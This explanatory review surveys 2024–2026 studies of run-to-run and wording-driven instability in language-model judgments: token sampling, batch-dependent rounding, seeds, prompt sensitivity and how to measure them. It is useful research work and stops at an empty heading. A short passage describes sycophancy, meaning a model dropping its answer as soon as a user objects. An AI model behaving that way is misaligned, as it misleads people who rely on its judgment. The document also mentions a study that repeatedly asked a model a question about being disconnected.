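# Run-to-Run Instability of Open-Ended Judgments in Language Models

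## Open-ended judgments and the ways they can vary

Language models often give different answers when asked the same question again. This matters most for open-ended judgments, such as forecasts, recommendations, rankings and advice, which can't be checked against an answer key when they are given. For example, an analyst might give a model a batch of customer feedback and ask, "What are the top customer pain points this month?" One answer might name billing errors, slow support and failed logins. A second answer from the same model, using the same feedback, might name billing errors, missing exports and confusing settings. A third might omit billing errors. Each answer would probably seem complete, and an analyst who asked only once would not see the other two.

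The answers above are made up, but the question comes from a real experiment. In *Same Feedback, Different Answer*, Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi (2026) asked eight frontier models a version of it and two similar questions, requesting ten answers to each question from the same 100 feedback records. They compared the answers in pairs and measured the share of themes in each pair that had no match in the other answer. On average, this share was 62% for Claude Fable 5, the steadiest model, and 88% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the least steady.

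Other judgments vary far less. *The Stability Trap*, a 2026 study of models that audit whether a text follows its instructions, found that repeated pass/fail verdicts agreed more than 99% of the time, although the reasoning behind them diverged. Such agreement doesn't prove accuracy, since a model can keep repeating the same wrong answer. Bagal and colleagues therefore do not claim that steadier answers are better.

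### How a model writes an answer

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one and adds it to the text. Columbia University's *Lec 10*, a set of course notes on text generation, describes this as a loop that runs until an end marker appears or the text reaches a length limit. The probabilities at each step depend on the tokens already drawn, so one different draw near the start can change the rest of the answer. For example, if the first pain point listed is "billing", the model generates the rest of the list as a continuation of that start.

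Temperature is a setting that controls how widely the draw ranges. The model first produces a score for each token, the logit $z_i$, and the temperature $T$ enters when the software turns scores into probabilities:

$$p_i(T) = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka gives an example with five candidate tokens, whose probabilities at temperature 1 are 0.50, 0.25, 0.15, 0.07 and 0.03. At temperature 0.5 they become roughly 0.734, 0.183, 0.066, 0.014 and 0.003. The ranking stays the same, but the leading token now has most of the probability. Two independent draws give the same token about 34% of the time from the first distribution and about 58% of the time from the second. An answer of several hundred tokens involves several hundred such draws, though at many positions one token is nearly certain.

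At a temperature of zero, many services always choose the highest-scoring token. In principle, the same prompt then produces the same answer every time, but large hosted models still vary somewhat because of small numerical differences in the computation.

Users of the newest models often have no such control. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave temperature out of their requests, and some values produce an error. According to a post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, OpenAI's reasoning models generally don't accept sampling settings either. Bagal and colleagues ran all eight models at the providers' defaults because the interfaces offered no common temperature control, so their figures roughly describe what an ordinary customer would have seen.

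### Runs and wordings

A run is one complete answer by a model to a prompt in a fresh conversation. Run-to-run variance is the spread of answers across runs with the same prompt, model and settings. Prompt sensitivity is the change in answers when someone alters the prompt in a way that should not change its meaning, such as by rephrasing a question or reordering its options.

Re-running a question and reordering its options can change a model's answers by very different amounts. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026) tested models on BBQ, a multiple-choice test for social bias. On an item that asks which parents are attentive, the very small model Qwen3.5-0.8B chose the low-income parents in one run and the affluent parents in two others. Re-running the test changed at most 4.2% of a model's choices, while swapping the order of the options changed between 38% and 73% of the choices of the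 same small models. These results are weak evidence about how a frontier model would write a forecast, but a tester who only re-ran the questions would have called these small models stable.

Disagreement between models is different from run-to-run instability. Two companies' models may give different forecasts even if each gives the same forecast every time. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) studies language models that grade other models' answers, and measures both how often one judge gives conflicting verdicts when re-run and how often different judges disagree. At temperature 1, the judges had a mean flip rate of 13.6% across re-runs. At that rate, re-running a judge on a benchmark of 100 questions would change about 14 outcomes.

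Models also change over time, so someone who asks a question in March and again in September may reach a different system under the same product name. OpenAI offers dated versions, but these expire. For example, gpt-5.1-2025-11-13 is scheduled to shut down on April 1, 2027. Researchers studying run-to-run variance therefore fix, or "pin," the version. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) pinned four judge models so that an update could not explain a flipped verdict, then ran three benchmarks ten times each at temperature zero. A pilot on 80 prompts had already found instability under a fixed version.

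A change in scores from one day to the next does not necessarily mean the model was updated. In *Interrupting the Loop* (2026), which used language models to rate passages of text, the same passage scored 5.24 one night and 4.48 the next. When Claude Opus 5 judged single passages five times each, the median spread of its scores was 0.71. The overnight gap of 0.76 is about that size, so ordinary run-to-run variance could account for it.

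Finally, a model may change its answer because a user objects to it. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model does this too readily. Sycophancy differs from run-to-run variance because the second answer responds to a different input, which now includes the objection. A model could give the same recommendation in a hundred fresh conversations and abandon it in every one as soon as the user objected. A second answer in the same conversation therefore does not count as a second run.

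### Splitting the variation into wording and runs

Suppose an experimenter asks a model for the probability of an event, using two wordings that mean the same thing, and runs each wording three times. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Wording | Three runs | Average | Variance within the wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60, 0.70, 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.0067 |
| B | 0.30, 0.40, 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.0067 |

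Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. A standard result in statistics, the law of total variance, divides it into two parts. With $Y$ for the answer and $W$ for the wording,

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathrm{Var}(E[Y \mid W]) + E[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid W)]$$

The first term measures how far apart the wordings' averages are. The overall average is 0.55 and each wording's average is 0.15 away from it, so this term is 0.15², or 0.0225. The second term is the average variance within a wording, 0.0067. The total variance is about 0.029, with 77% from differences between wordings and 23% from differences between runs.

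An experimenter who used only wording A would see forecasts between 0.60 and 0.80 and might conclude that the model's forecast is about 0.70, give or take 0.10. More runs of wording A would not reveal the lower forecasts that wording B produces. The split is less reliable when runs are few, because an average of three runs is uncertain and some of the gap between the two wordings is run-to-run scatter. A careful study needs more runs or a statistical correction.

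The same arithmetic works for other sources of variation. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing which brands language models recommend, asked three models 250 questions, five times each, and counted the brands in every answer. It reports a reliability coefficient, which is the share of the variance in brand counts that reflects lasting differences between model-question pairs. The coefficient was 0.84 for a single run, with the remaining 16% of the variance coming from scatter between runs. It was 0.96 for the average of five runs. This is a lenient test of stability because the number of brands can stay the same while the brands themselves change.

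### Noise and bias

Psychologists studied this problem in people before anyone tested language models for it. In *Noise* (2021), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the management scholar Olivier Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein distinguish noise, the scatter of judgments around their own average, from bias, the distance of that average from the truth. In McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Sibony gives the example of people planning kitchen renovations. They all underestimate how long the work will take, which is bias, and no two give the same estimate, which is noise. Researchers can measure noise from several judgments of the same case without knowing the right answer, which they would need to measure bias. They can therefore measure the noise in a forecast years before the event.

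A noise audit compares the decisions that people in an organization make on identical cases, when their judgments ought to be interchangeable. At one insurance company, according to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*, the median difference between underwriters' prices for the same policy was 55% of the average of the two prices. For claims adjusters' payouts on the same claim, it was 43%. Insurance Thought Leadership gives the example of quotes of $9,500 and $16,700, which differ by $7,200, or 55% of their $13,100 average. When Kahneman and his coauthors asked 828 senior executives in various industries how much variation they expected in expert judgments, the median answer was 10%. Kahneman told Hidden Brain's *Our Noisy Minds* that nobody had expected a figure like 55%, and that it prompted the work that led to the book *Noise*.

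The insurance audit compared different people, so its closest counterpart among language models is disagreement between models. Run-to-run variance is more like what the book calls occasion noise, where one person judges the same case differently at different times. People do this when they see a problem twice without recognizing it, and Kahneman cites judges whose sentences vary with the outside temperature. The book tentatively suggests that occasion noise is usually smaller than the lasting differences between people.

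Occasion noise is hard to study in people because they remember cases they have already judged. An underwriter who sees the same file twice in a week is likely to notice. But a researcher can ask a model the same question a thousand times in fresh conversations, and no run will be affected by the earlier ones. The sources of the noise also differ, since mood and fatigue have no obvious equivalent in token sampling.

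A language model that samples its answers can return different judgments on the same question from one run to the next, even if its weights don't change. In the 2021 interview, Sibony recommended algorithms as one cure for noise, arguing that a machine returns the same judgment as long as its algorithm stays the same. His argument holds for a fixed scoring formula but not for such a language model.

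### Two measures: the Brier score and the Jaccard index

The Brier score measures the accuracy of a probability forecast as the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.70 scores (0.70 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.70² = 0.49 if it does not. A forecaster who always answers 0.50 scores 0.25 whatever the outcome.

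The Brier score also penalizes noise. If the event in the example above happens, the six forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.232, while their mean, 0.55, scores 0.203 as a single forecast. The difference of 0.029 equals the total variance worked out earlier, and it would be the same if the event did not happen. The remaining 0.203 is the squared distance between the mean forecast and the outcome, which averaging does not reduce. Neither a single forecast's score nor calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often events occur, shows whether another run would have produced the same number.

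The usual measure for comparing two lists is the Jaccard index, the number of items they share divided by the number of distinct items across both. The first two answers to the analyst's question share one complaint, billing errors, out of five distinct complaints, so their Jaccard index is 1/5, or 0.2. Two lists with the same items score 1 even if the order differs, so a change in priorities needs a separate measure. Bagal and colleagues use a closely related measure, theme churn, which divides the number of unmatched items in both lists by the lists' total length. For the analyst's first two answers, it is 4/6, or 0.67.

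Both measures need a rule for deciding when two items are the same, because one run may produce "slow support" where another produces "long waits for help". Bagal and colleagues convert each theme's name into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and match two names if their similarity reaches 0.82. In a second batch of Claude Fable 5 runs on 100 records, theme churn rose as the threshold became stricter, from 0.36 at 0.76 to 0.55 at 0.82 and 0.81 at 0.90. List overlap figures from two studies are therefore comparable only if both studies matched items in much the same way.

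## Why the same prompt produces different answers

At default settings, answers vary from run to run because the model draws tokens at random. Tools such as web search can add to this variation, because the model may read different pages in each run. Rounding in the computer's arithmetic can also change an answer, even at a temperature of zero.

### Sampling and the path of an answer

Two runs of the same prompt start with the same probabilities and stay identical until they draw different tokens. In a long text, they eventually do. If two runs had a 98% chance of drawing the same token at every step, they would match for 100 tokens only about 13% of the time. Most differences are harmless, such as "big" in place of "large". A difference can matter much more when it comes early in a chain of reasoning, the working text that many models write before the final answer.

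Suppose someone asks a model whether two companies will complete a merger by June. In one run, the reasoning might begin "Most announced mergers close", continue with the companies' progress so far, and end at a probability of 80%. In another, it might begin "Regulators have objected", continue with similar deals that failed, and end at 45%. Any chain of reasoning can diverge like this between runs. The two runs can converge again if the second later considers how often mergers usually succeed, but it may not.

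In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) repeatedly asked Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, a multiple-choice question about being disconnected. The model's choice switched between A and B on almost every sample. The researchers picked this question because it had one of the highest variances in their data, so most questions vary less.

### Searches and other tools

A model writes its search queries token by token, like the rest of its output, so the queries can differ between runs. For the merger question, one run might search for the regulator's decision and another for the shareholders' vote. The search engine then returns different pages, so the model continues from different evidence in each run. Even an identical query can return different results if a news site publishes a story between the two runs.

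A researcher can separate these causes by saving the pages from one run and using them in all the others. Any remaining variation comes from how the model handles the same evidence. This variation can be large, as Bagal and colleagues found with their fixed set of feedback records.

The closest measurements of tool use come from coding. Hägele and colleagues gave models 500 software problems from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real bug reports, and ran each problem 30 times. In each run, the model could issue commands and edit files over as many as 250 messages, and the researchers recorded which tests the finished code passed. When they split each problem's runs at the median number of actions, the longer runs had similar average scores to the shorter ones, but their errors were much less consistent. Web research may behave differently, because a forecaster gets no feedback like the errors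 a coding agent can see when it runs its code.

### Rounding, batches and near-ties

The answers of hosted models vary somewhat even at temperature zero, when tokens are not chosen at random. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) traces this variation to the order in which the hardware adds numbers.

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of addition can change the total. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits can get two different totals for 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Real computers keep more digits, so the differences are smaller, but they still occur. When Thinking Machines Lab added the same eight numbers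 in 10,000 random orders, it got 102 different totals.

The calculation that produces a language model's token scores normally contains no step whose order depends on timing. Thinking Machines Lab therefore rejects the popular explanation that the order of additions changes because a graphics processor performs many at once and the order depends on which part finishes first. The same matrix multiplication on a graphics processor gave exactly the same result 1,000 times in a row. A server that received exactly the same set of requests would produce exactly the same output.

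To save time, however, a server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the service is. With a large batch, each processor core can add up all the numbers for one request. With a small batch, that arrangement would leave some cores idle, so the software may split a single sum among several cores and then combine the partial totals. This changes the order of the additions and therefore the rounding. The scores for one person's prompt thus depend slightly on how many other people are using the service, even though no text passes between requests.

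These rounding changes usually don't affect the answer. If the best token's score is 14.0 and the next best is 11.0, a change of 0.02 does not alter which token is chosen. If the scores are 14.01 and 14.00, the same change can put the second token first. The model then continues from a different token, and the rest of the text can differ, as it can after a random draw. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, reasoning models are especially prone to this because small rounding differences in early tokens can lead to different chains of thought. Changing the number or version of the graphics processors can have the same effect as changing the batch size.

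Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, 1,000 times at temperature zero. It received 80 distinct completions, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the 103rd token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". Both are correct, since Queens is part of the city. The count of 80 therefore measures differences in text, and the number of materially different accounts may be far smaller.

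Answers can also change between runs at temperature zero with a fixed seed. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, used these settings to run five models ten times each on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. Accuracy varied by up to 15% between runs. GPT-4o chose the same option in all ten runs for only half of the college mathematics questions, but for 99.6% of the questions in a simple navigation task. Longer outputs tended to be less stable. The researchers could not inspect the hosted systems, but a small model they ran on their own hardware, without the usual speed optimizations, gave the same output every time, which fits the later explanation. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages may not hold for newer models.

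### Deterministic inference in 2026

Inference, or running a trained model, is deterministic if the same request always produces the same output. Thinking Machines Lab made inference deterministic by having the software add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. With this change, all 1,000 completions of the Feynman prompt were identical. In a separate test on a smaller model, the change increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 to 42 seconds.

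Two widely used programs for serving models, vLLM and SGLang, now have modes meant to produce the same output each time a prompt is run. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested two configurations of each program on two small models, comparing token scores down to the last bit. On Llama3.1-8B, three of the four configurations passed every comparison. On Gemma3-4B, all four showed mismatches in every category of test. Scores changed with batch size, but also when the server split a long prompt into pieces of a different size or reused stored work from an earlier request. A mismatch in the last bit need not change any token, so a reader would notice fewer differences than these tests detected. The researchers' own system matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, though it runs more slowly than the ordinary modes of vLLM and SGLang.

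Slow speed has been the main obstacle to wider use of deterministic inference. In January, *LLM-42* (2026) described a case in which one request for deterministic output forced a whole batch through slower software and cut throughput by 56%. It found that such inference was used mostly for debugging and verification. By August, *CoRun* (2026) had controlled the shape of each computation to produce deterministic output with 15% to 324% more throughput than the batch-invariant approach. An organization that runs its own models can therefore get repeatable output if it tests its setup and accepts some loss of speed.

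Customers of commercial services have fewer options, because Anthropic and OpenAI restrict temperature on their newest models. The practice goes back to at least 2025. A user's post in *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, shows that an August 2025 model rejected a temperature of 0.2 because it supported only the default of 1. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists 1.0 as the only temperature allowed for that model. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, also fixes the temperature of Kimi K2.6.

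OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, ignores the temperature setting for Claude Opus 4.7. A developer who sends temperature zero may believe that the answers are deterministic when they are ordinary random samples. For models that always sample at temperature 1, the random draw probably causes far more of the variation than rounding does.

### Whether longer reasoning makes answers steadier

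Users can often still control how much these models reason. According to Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*, reasoning is always on in both models, and its length varies from request to request. AWS lists five effort levels for Fable 5.1, from low to max. More reasoning could make answers more consistent by giving the model room to correct mistakes, or less consistent by adding points where runs can diverge.

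*The Hot Mess of AI* is the main study of this question. Its researchers worked with Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open-weight Qwen3 family, all released in 2025. They collected at least 30 answers per question and divided the error into bias and variance. Their main measure, error-incoherence, is the share of the error that comes from variance:

$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}}$$

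A value of 0 means that the model makes the same error every time, and a value of 1 means that its errors have no consistent direction. The six invented merger-style forecasts in the previous section's table have a variance of 0.029. If the event happened, their average Brier score would be 0.232, and their error-incoherence would be about 0.13.

Hägele and colleagues found that error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. This could be because harder questions take longer, so they also compared long and short runs of the same science question. The longer half of the runs had clearly higher error-incoherence and almost the same accuracy, so a run that happens to be long is a sign of instability. When they raised the reasoning budget, a setting that allows the model to reason for longer,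 error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

Two details limit how far these results apply to open-ended judgments. For the science questions, the 30 answers came from ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt, with three runs each, so the variance includes some prompt sensitivity. The measure also works only for questions with a correct answer, so the researchers removed the answer options from the safety questions, converted the free-text answers into numbers, as Bagal and colleagues did with theme names, and measured their spread. The spread generally grew with longer reasoning. This result is the closest to advice or forecasts, although the spread can also reflect differences in wording.

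Soon after the paper's release, the blogger RobertM objected in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that measuring incoherence as a share of error doesn't show how large the error is. A model that is almost always right can score as highly incoherent if its few errors are random, and a broken model that always gives the same answer scores as perfectly coherent. RobertM also disputed the paper's emphasis on cases where larger models were more incoherent. For the Gemma3 family, error-incoherence fell with model size on four of five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest.

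In the comments under the post, one member of the research team agreed that "coherence" was a confusing name and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency". Another revised the accompanying blog post but defended the paper, saying the link between task length and error-incoherence was extremely robust. The objection about shares is weaker for the effect of length, because the paper's appendix shows that variance itself also rose on questions with longer reasoning, and faster than bias did.

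Why longer reasoning goes with more varied answers remains an open question. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* points out that a short plausible argument may support only one or two of the options, while a long one can be built for several. Longer runs of the same question would then vary more because of the question, regardless of the model. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that the hot mess paper's single measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies. Neither objection removes the correlation, but both make it unsafe to conclude that shorter reasoning would produce steadier answers.

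### What a fixed seed does

A seed is the number that starts a random number generator. The same seed always gives the same sequence of draws, so if the token scores are also identical, the answer repeats. In *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation*, Blackwell, Barry and Cohn (2024) found that a small Llama 3 model running on a Mac gave the same answers whenever they fixed the seed. Fixing the seed and setting the temperature to zero reduced the variation in most of the hosted models they tested, but no combination of settings removed it from all of them.

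Fixing the random seed makes a model repeat one sample without narrowing the distribution it samples from. Suppose a model recommends supplier A in 60% of runs and supplier B in 40%. A company fixes the seed at 7 and gets A. It will get A every time it runs the prompt with that seed, but with a seed of 8 it might have got B every time. Running the prompt 1,000 times with the same seed therefore teaches the company no more about the two suppliers than running it once. To find out that the model often recommends B, the company has to change the seed between runs.

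Temperature zero also hides how much a model's answers vary, and the answer it gives may not be the most common one under sampling. Suppose a model's reply to a yes-or-no question begins with "Yes" 40% of the time, "No" 35% and "Unlikely" 25%. At temperature zero the reply always begins with "Yes", although 60% of sampled replies would begin with a negative answer.

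## Changes of wording that should not matter

A fixed seed or a temperature of zero doesn't guarantee the same answer when someone rewords the question, because the new wording changes the token scores and may change which token scores highest.

### What counts as the same question

Prompt sensitivity is a fault only if the new wording asks the same thing. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) treats a change as harmless if it leaves the correct answer the same and removes nothing a reader needs to find it. Open-ended judgments have no agreed correct answer, so for them a change should count as harmless if it gives a careful person no reason to answer differently.

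| Change | Example | Same question? |
|---|---|---|
| Separator | "Answer:" becomes "Answer -" | Yes |
| Synonym | "Will the bank cut rates?" becomes "Will the bank lower rates?" | Yes, if the words are interchangeable here |
| Reordered options | "Supplier A or B?" becomes "Supplier B or A?" | Yes, unless the order carries information or one option is "all of the above" |
| Negation | "Will the merger close?" becomes "Will the merger fail to close?" | No |
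| Added detail | "Which laptop should I buy?" gains "I edit video" | No, because the detail bears on the answer |

A model that gives a merger a 70% chance of closing should give it a 30% chance of failing to close. Answering 70% to both questions is a logical contradiction rather than prompt sensitivity, because the two answers should differ.

Small changes in wording can accidentally alter a question's meaning. Romanou and colleagues used a language model to check 2,400 of their riskiest alterations, such as typos and deleted words, and found five that damaged the question. Splitting up "greater than", for example, can break the logic of a comparison. Stray spaces also matter more in code than in prose. Qwen-32B solved 37.2% of the tasks in HumanEval, a programming test, when the prompts were clean, but only 0.9% when they had word-level changes, because it copied the broken words into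 its programs, which then failed to run.

Some published wordings were never equivalent. In the master's thesis *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) discarded several templates (fixed wordings with a gap for the question). In one, the model had to say what "Where is the Eiffel Tower?" was asking for, and the correct answer was "other location", which nobody could guess without a list of the categories. A study that kept such templates would overstate the model's sensitivity to wording.

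Added details are the hardest to classify. A user's age may be irrelevant when choosing a laptop but decisive when choosing a pension. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, rewrote prompts in five ways, including inserting unrelated trivia and adding hedges such as "roughly". The trivia does not change the task, but a hedge may, because "roughly 500 words" permits answers that "500 words" rules out.

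### Early measurements

The first large studies found big effects. In 2024, Melanie Sclar and colleagues published FormatSpread, which varies only a prompt's formatting, such as its separators, capital letters and spacing, and measures the gap between the best and worst format. The gap in accuracy reached 76 percentage points, according to Sadrieh, but was typically smaller. In the same year, Moran Mizrahi and colleagues tested paraphrased instructions on 20 models and 39 tasks, with more than 6.5 million instances. Paraphrasing changed both the models' scores and their ranking, so which of two models scored higher could depend on the wording. Both studies used models from 2024 or earlier.

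### Whether the sensitivity comes from the marking

A low score can come from the way a test is marked. Suppose the correct answer is "B" and the model replies "the second option". A program that looks for the letter marks this wrong. On multiple-choice tests, many researchers compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the options, instead of reading its reply, and count the most probable option as its answer.

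Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested how much of the reported sensitivity comes from such methods. They ran seven models from 2024 and early 2025 on six benchmarks, with 12 templates each, and had a language model judge whether each reply matched the correct answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the usual scoring gave Gemma-2 an accuracy between 0.25 and 0.90, depending on the template. An accuracy of 0.25 is about what random guessing would get on four-option questions, which suggests that the scoring had failed. When the judge scored the replies instead, the standard deviation of accuracy across templates fell from 0.28 to 0.005.

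Rankings also became steadier. Among the four open models, the average correlation between the rankings from two templates (1 means an identical order) rose from 0.30 to 0.92 on ARC-Challenge, and from 0.15 to only 0.50 on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. On a mathematics benchmark, a program that recognized equivalent expressions gave results about as stable as the judge model's, so a judge model was not always necessary.

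Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artifact of evaluation, but their check by human markers supports a narrower claim. The markers graded answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. The 12 answers were all right or all wrong for 73% of the questions and mixed for the other 27%. On GPQA, they were mixed for 48% of the questions.

Average accuracy can stay the same while many answers change. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly with one wording, and with a second wording it gets ten of those wrong but ten others right. Accuracy is still 80%, although the result has changed on 20 questions. Sadrieh measured how common this pattern is by comparing two gaps between the best and worst template. One is calculated for each question and then averaged, and the other is calculated for the whole dataset. In the example, the first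 would be 20 percentage points and the second would be zero. On average, 54% of the per-question gap did not appear in the dataset gap, because different templates were best for different questions.

Romanou and colleagues tested a wider range of changes on newer models, including two commercial models from 2025. Some changes put typos or extra spaces in individual words. Others put quotation marks or blank lines around the prompt, added a persona or an emotional phrase, or paraphrased the question. The table gives the accuracy lost, in percentage points, under the worst change of each type, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

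| Model | Damaged words | Padding | Added text | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

The typo test was severe, since its default setting gave each word a 50% chance of being altered. The paraphrase result for GPT-5 is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 12.4 points.

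Romanou and colleagues also separated sensitivity from the difficulty of the questions. They used the law of total variance, as in the earlier example with two wordings, but grouped the results by question and counted a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Variance between questions arises when some questions are harder than others, and variance within questions arises when a model answers the same question correctly under some versions of the prompt but not others. They call the within-question share of the total variance brittleness. Suppose a model answers one question correctly under all four versions and another under only two of the four. The variance between questions is 0.0625 and the variance within them is 0.125, so brittleness is two thirds. It was about half for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones.

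These shares are upper limits, because the researchers ran each version of a question only once and so counted any run-to-run variance as brittleness. A high share also doesn't necessarily mean that many answers changed, because the share rises when questions differ little in difficulty.

The two studies agree about paraphrases more than their conclusions suggest. In *Brittlebench*, paraphrasing lowered the scores of seven of the eight main models by at most 1.2 points, which fits the stable averages that Hua and colleagues found with reworded templates. The larger losses in *Brittlebench* came mostly from damaged words and padding, which Hua and colleagues did not test. Both teams had GPT-4o write the paraphrases, and Romanou and colleagues note that models may handle another model's standardized language more easily than human phrasing.

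Both results can therefore be correct. Clean rewording barely changes average accuracy if the scoring is good, while damaged text lowers it. Individual answers change in either case. The size of the drops in *Brittlebench* is less certain, because its scoring program read the answer only from a designated field. A model that reasoned correctly but left out the field lost a point that a judge might have awarded.

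Scoring models by the probabilities they assign to possible answers can also hide their sensitivity to wording. Sadrieh found a smaller gap between the best and worst templates with this method than when he scored the text that the models wrote. A model can keep ranking the right option first even when its written answer changes.

### How a small change can move an answer

*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (Liu and Chu, 2026) gives a mathematical explanation of why harmless changes in wording affect a model's output. A language model processes a prompt in a series of layers. Each layer produces a hidden state, a long list of numbers that represents the text so far, and the last layer's hidden state determines the probability of each possible next token. Two prompts with the same meaning produce two hidden states, $h_0$ and $h_1$.

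The account first asks how much the log probability of a particular next token, $y$, changes between the two prompts. If the states are close together, a first-order Taylor expansion gives an approximate answer. It treats the model as a straight slope near $h_0$ and multiplies the steepness of the slope, or gradient, by the step from one state to the other:

$$\Delta \log \pi(y) \approx \nabla_h \log \pi(y \mid h_0)^{\top} (h_1 - h_0)$$

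The step may run straight up the slope or partly across it. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives the largest change possible in any direction, which is the length of the gradient times the distance between the states:

$$|\Delta \log \pi(y)| \lesssim \|\nabla_h \log \pi(y \mid h_0)\| \cdot \|h_1 - h_0\|$$

Suppose the gradient has length 0.02 and the token starts with probability 0.30. If the states are 5 units apart, the log probability can change by at most 0.1, which keeps the probability between about 0.27 and 0.33. If they are 50 units apart, it can change by up to 1, so the probability could be anywhere from about 0.11 to 0.82.

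This limit would be small if a model moved prompts with the same meaning closer together. Liu and Chu found something similar in an image classifier, where pictures of the same kind of object move closer together through most of the layers. But in Llama 3.2 3B, they found that the distance between equivalent prompts grew from almost 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank, but not enough to offset this growth, so the limit rose.

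A high limit allows a large change but does not cause one, so Liu and Chu forced the two states to be equal at a chosen layer. This consistently reduced the sensitivity, which supports their account, although some reduction was to be expected once the later layers started from the same state. Within each model family, models with a higher limit also tended to score higher on an existing measure of prompt sensitivity.

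The account also helps explain why typos do more harm than paraphrases. In a test on open-ended instructions, typos moved the hidden state furthest, followed by changes in spacing and punctuation, then paraphrases. A typo can break a familiar word into unfamiliar tokens, while a paraphrase that replaces a few words leaves most tokens intact.

The main weakness is that the straight-slope approximation is reliable only for small steps, so it is least reliable in the late layers, where the states are furthest apart. Liu and Chu also studied only the next token, in models with at most 4 billion parameters. In a long answer, a change in one token can change later tokens, as with the random draws and rounding differences described earlier.

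### Fine-tuning and model size

In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 50 open models by splitting each model's score for the correct answer into contributions from groups of words. For example, "green hand" can mean a beginner, which neither word means alone. Suppose the score is 0.2 with both words hidden, 0.3 with only "green" visible, 0.4 with only "hand" visible and 1.5 with both visible. The words' separate effects, 0.1 and 0.2, would bring the score to 0.5. The remaining 1.0 is the interaction between the two words.

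The researchers then changed small details of the template, such as capital letters and separators, and recalculated the interactions. When the model's answer changed, about half of the important interactions switched from supporting the correct answer to opposing it, or the reverse. Most interactions were unstable even when the answer stayed the same. On the researchers' scale from 0 (no change) to 2, the steadiest model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, scored 1.27 and the least steady, Mistral-7B-v0.3, scored 1.75. A model can therefore give the same answer with quite different internal patterns, which a user would not notice.

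Almost all models fine-tuned to follow instructions were less sensitive to wording than their base versions. Larger models were less sensitive than smaller ones in the same series, and including one worked example in the prompt also reduced sensitivity considerably. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts, were more sensitive than ordinary models. The improvements came mainly in interactions between a few words. Interactions among many words stayed unstable, which may matter for long questions whose answer depends on several conditions.

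Other studies disagree about whether larger models are less sensitive to wording. *RoParQ* (2025) found that larger models were usually more consistent across paraphrased questions, though gaps remained. Romanou and colleagues found that the commercial models lost about as much accuracy as open ones. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) studied models that score a sequence of actions against a written instruction, and found that larger models tended to be more sensitive to paraphrases. Size probably helps with simple formatting changes, but it does not guarantee consistency on other tasks.

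Reasoning before answering doesn't reliably make models less sensitive to wording. According to *ROBORMBENCH*, it made GPT-5.1 less sensitive to paraphrases but Claude Sonnet 4.6 more sensitive. In *Brittlebench*, damaged words lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by an average of 2.8 points without reasoning and 2.4 points with it.

### Training models to ignore wording

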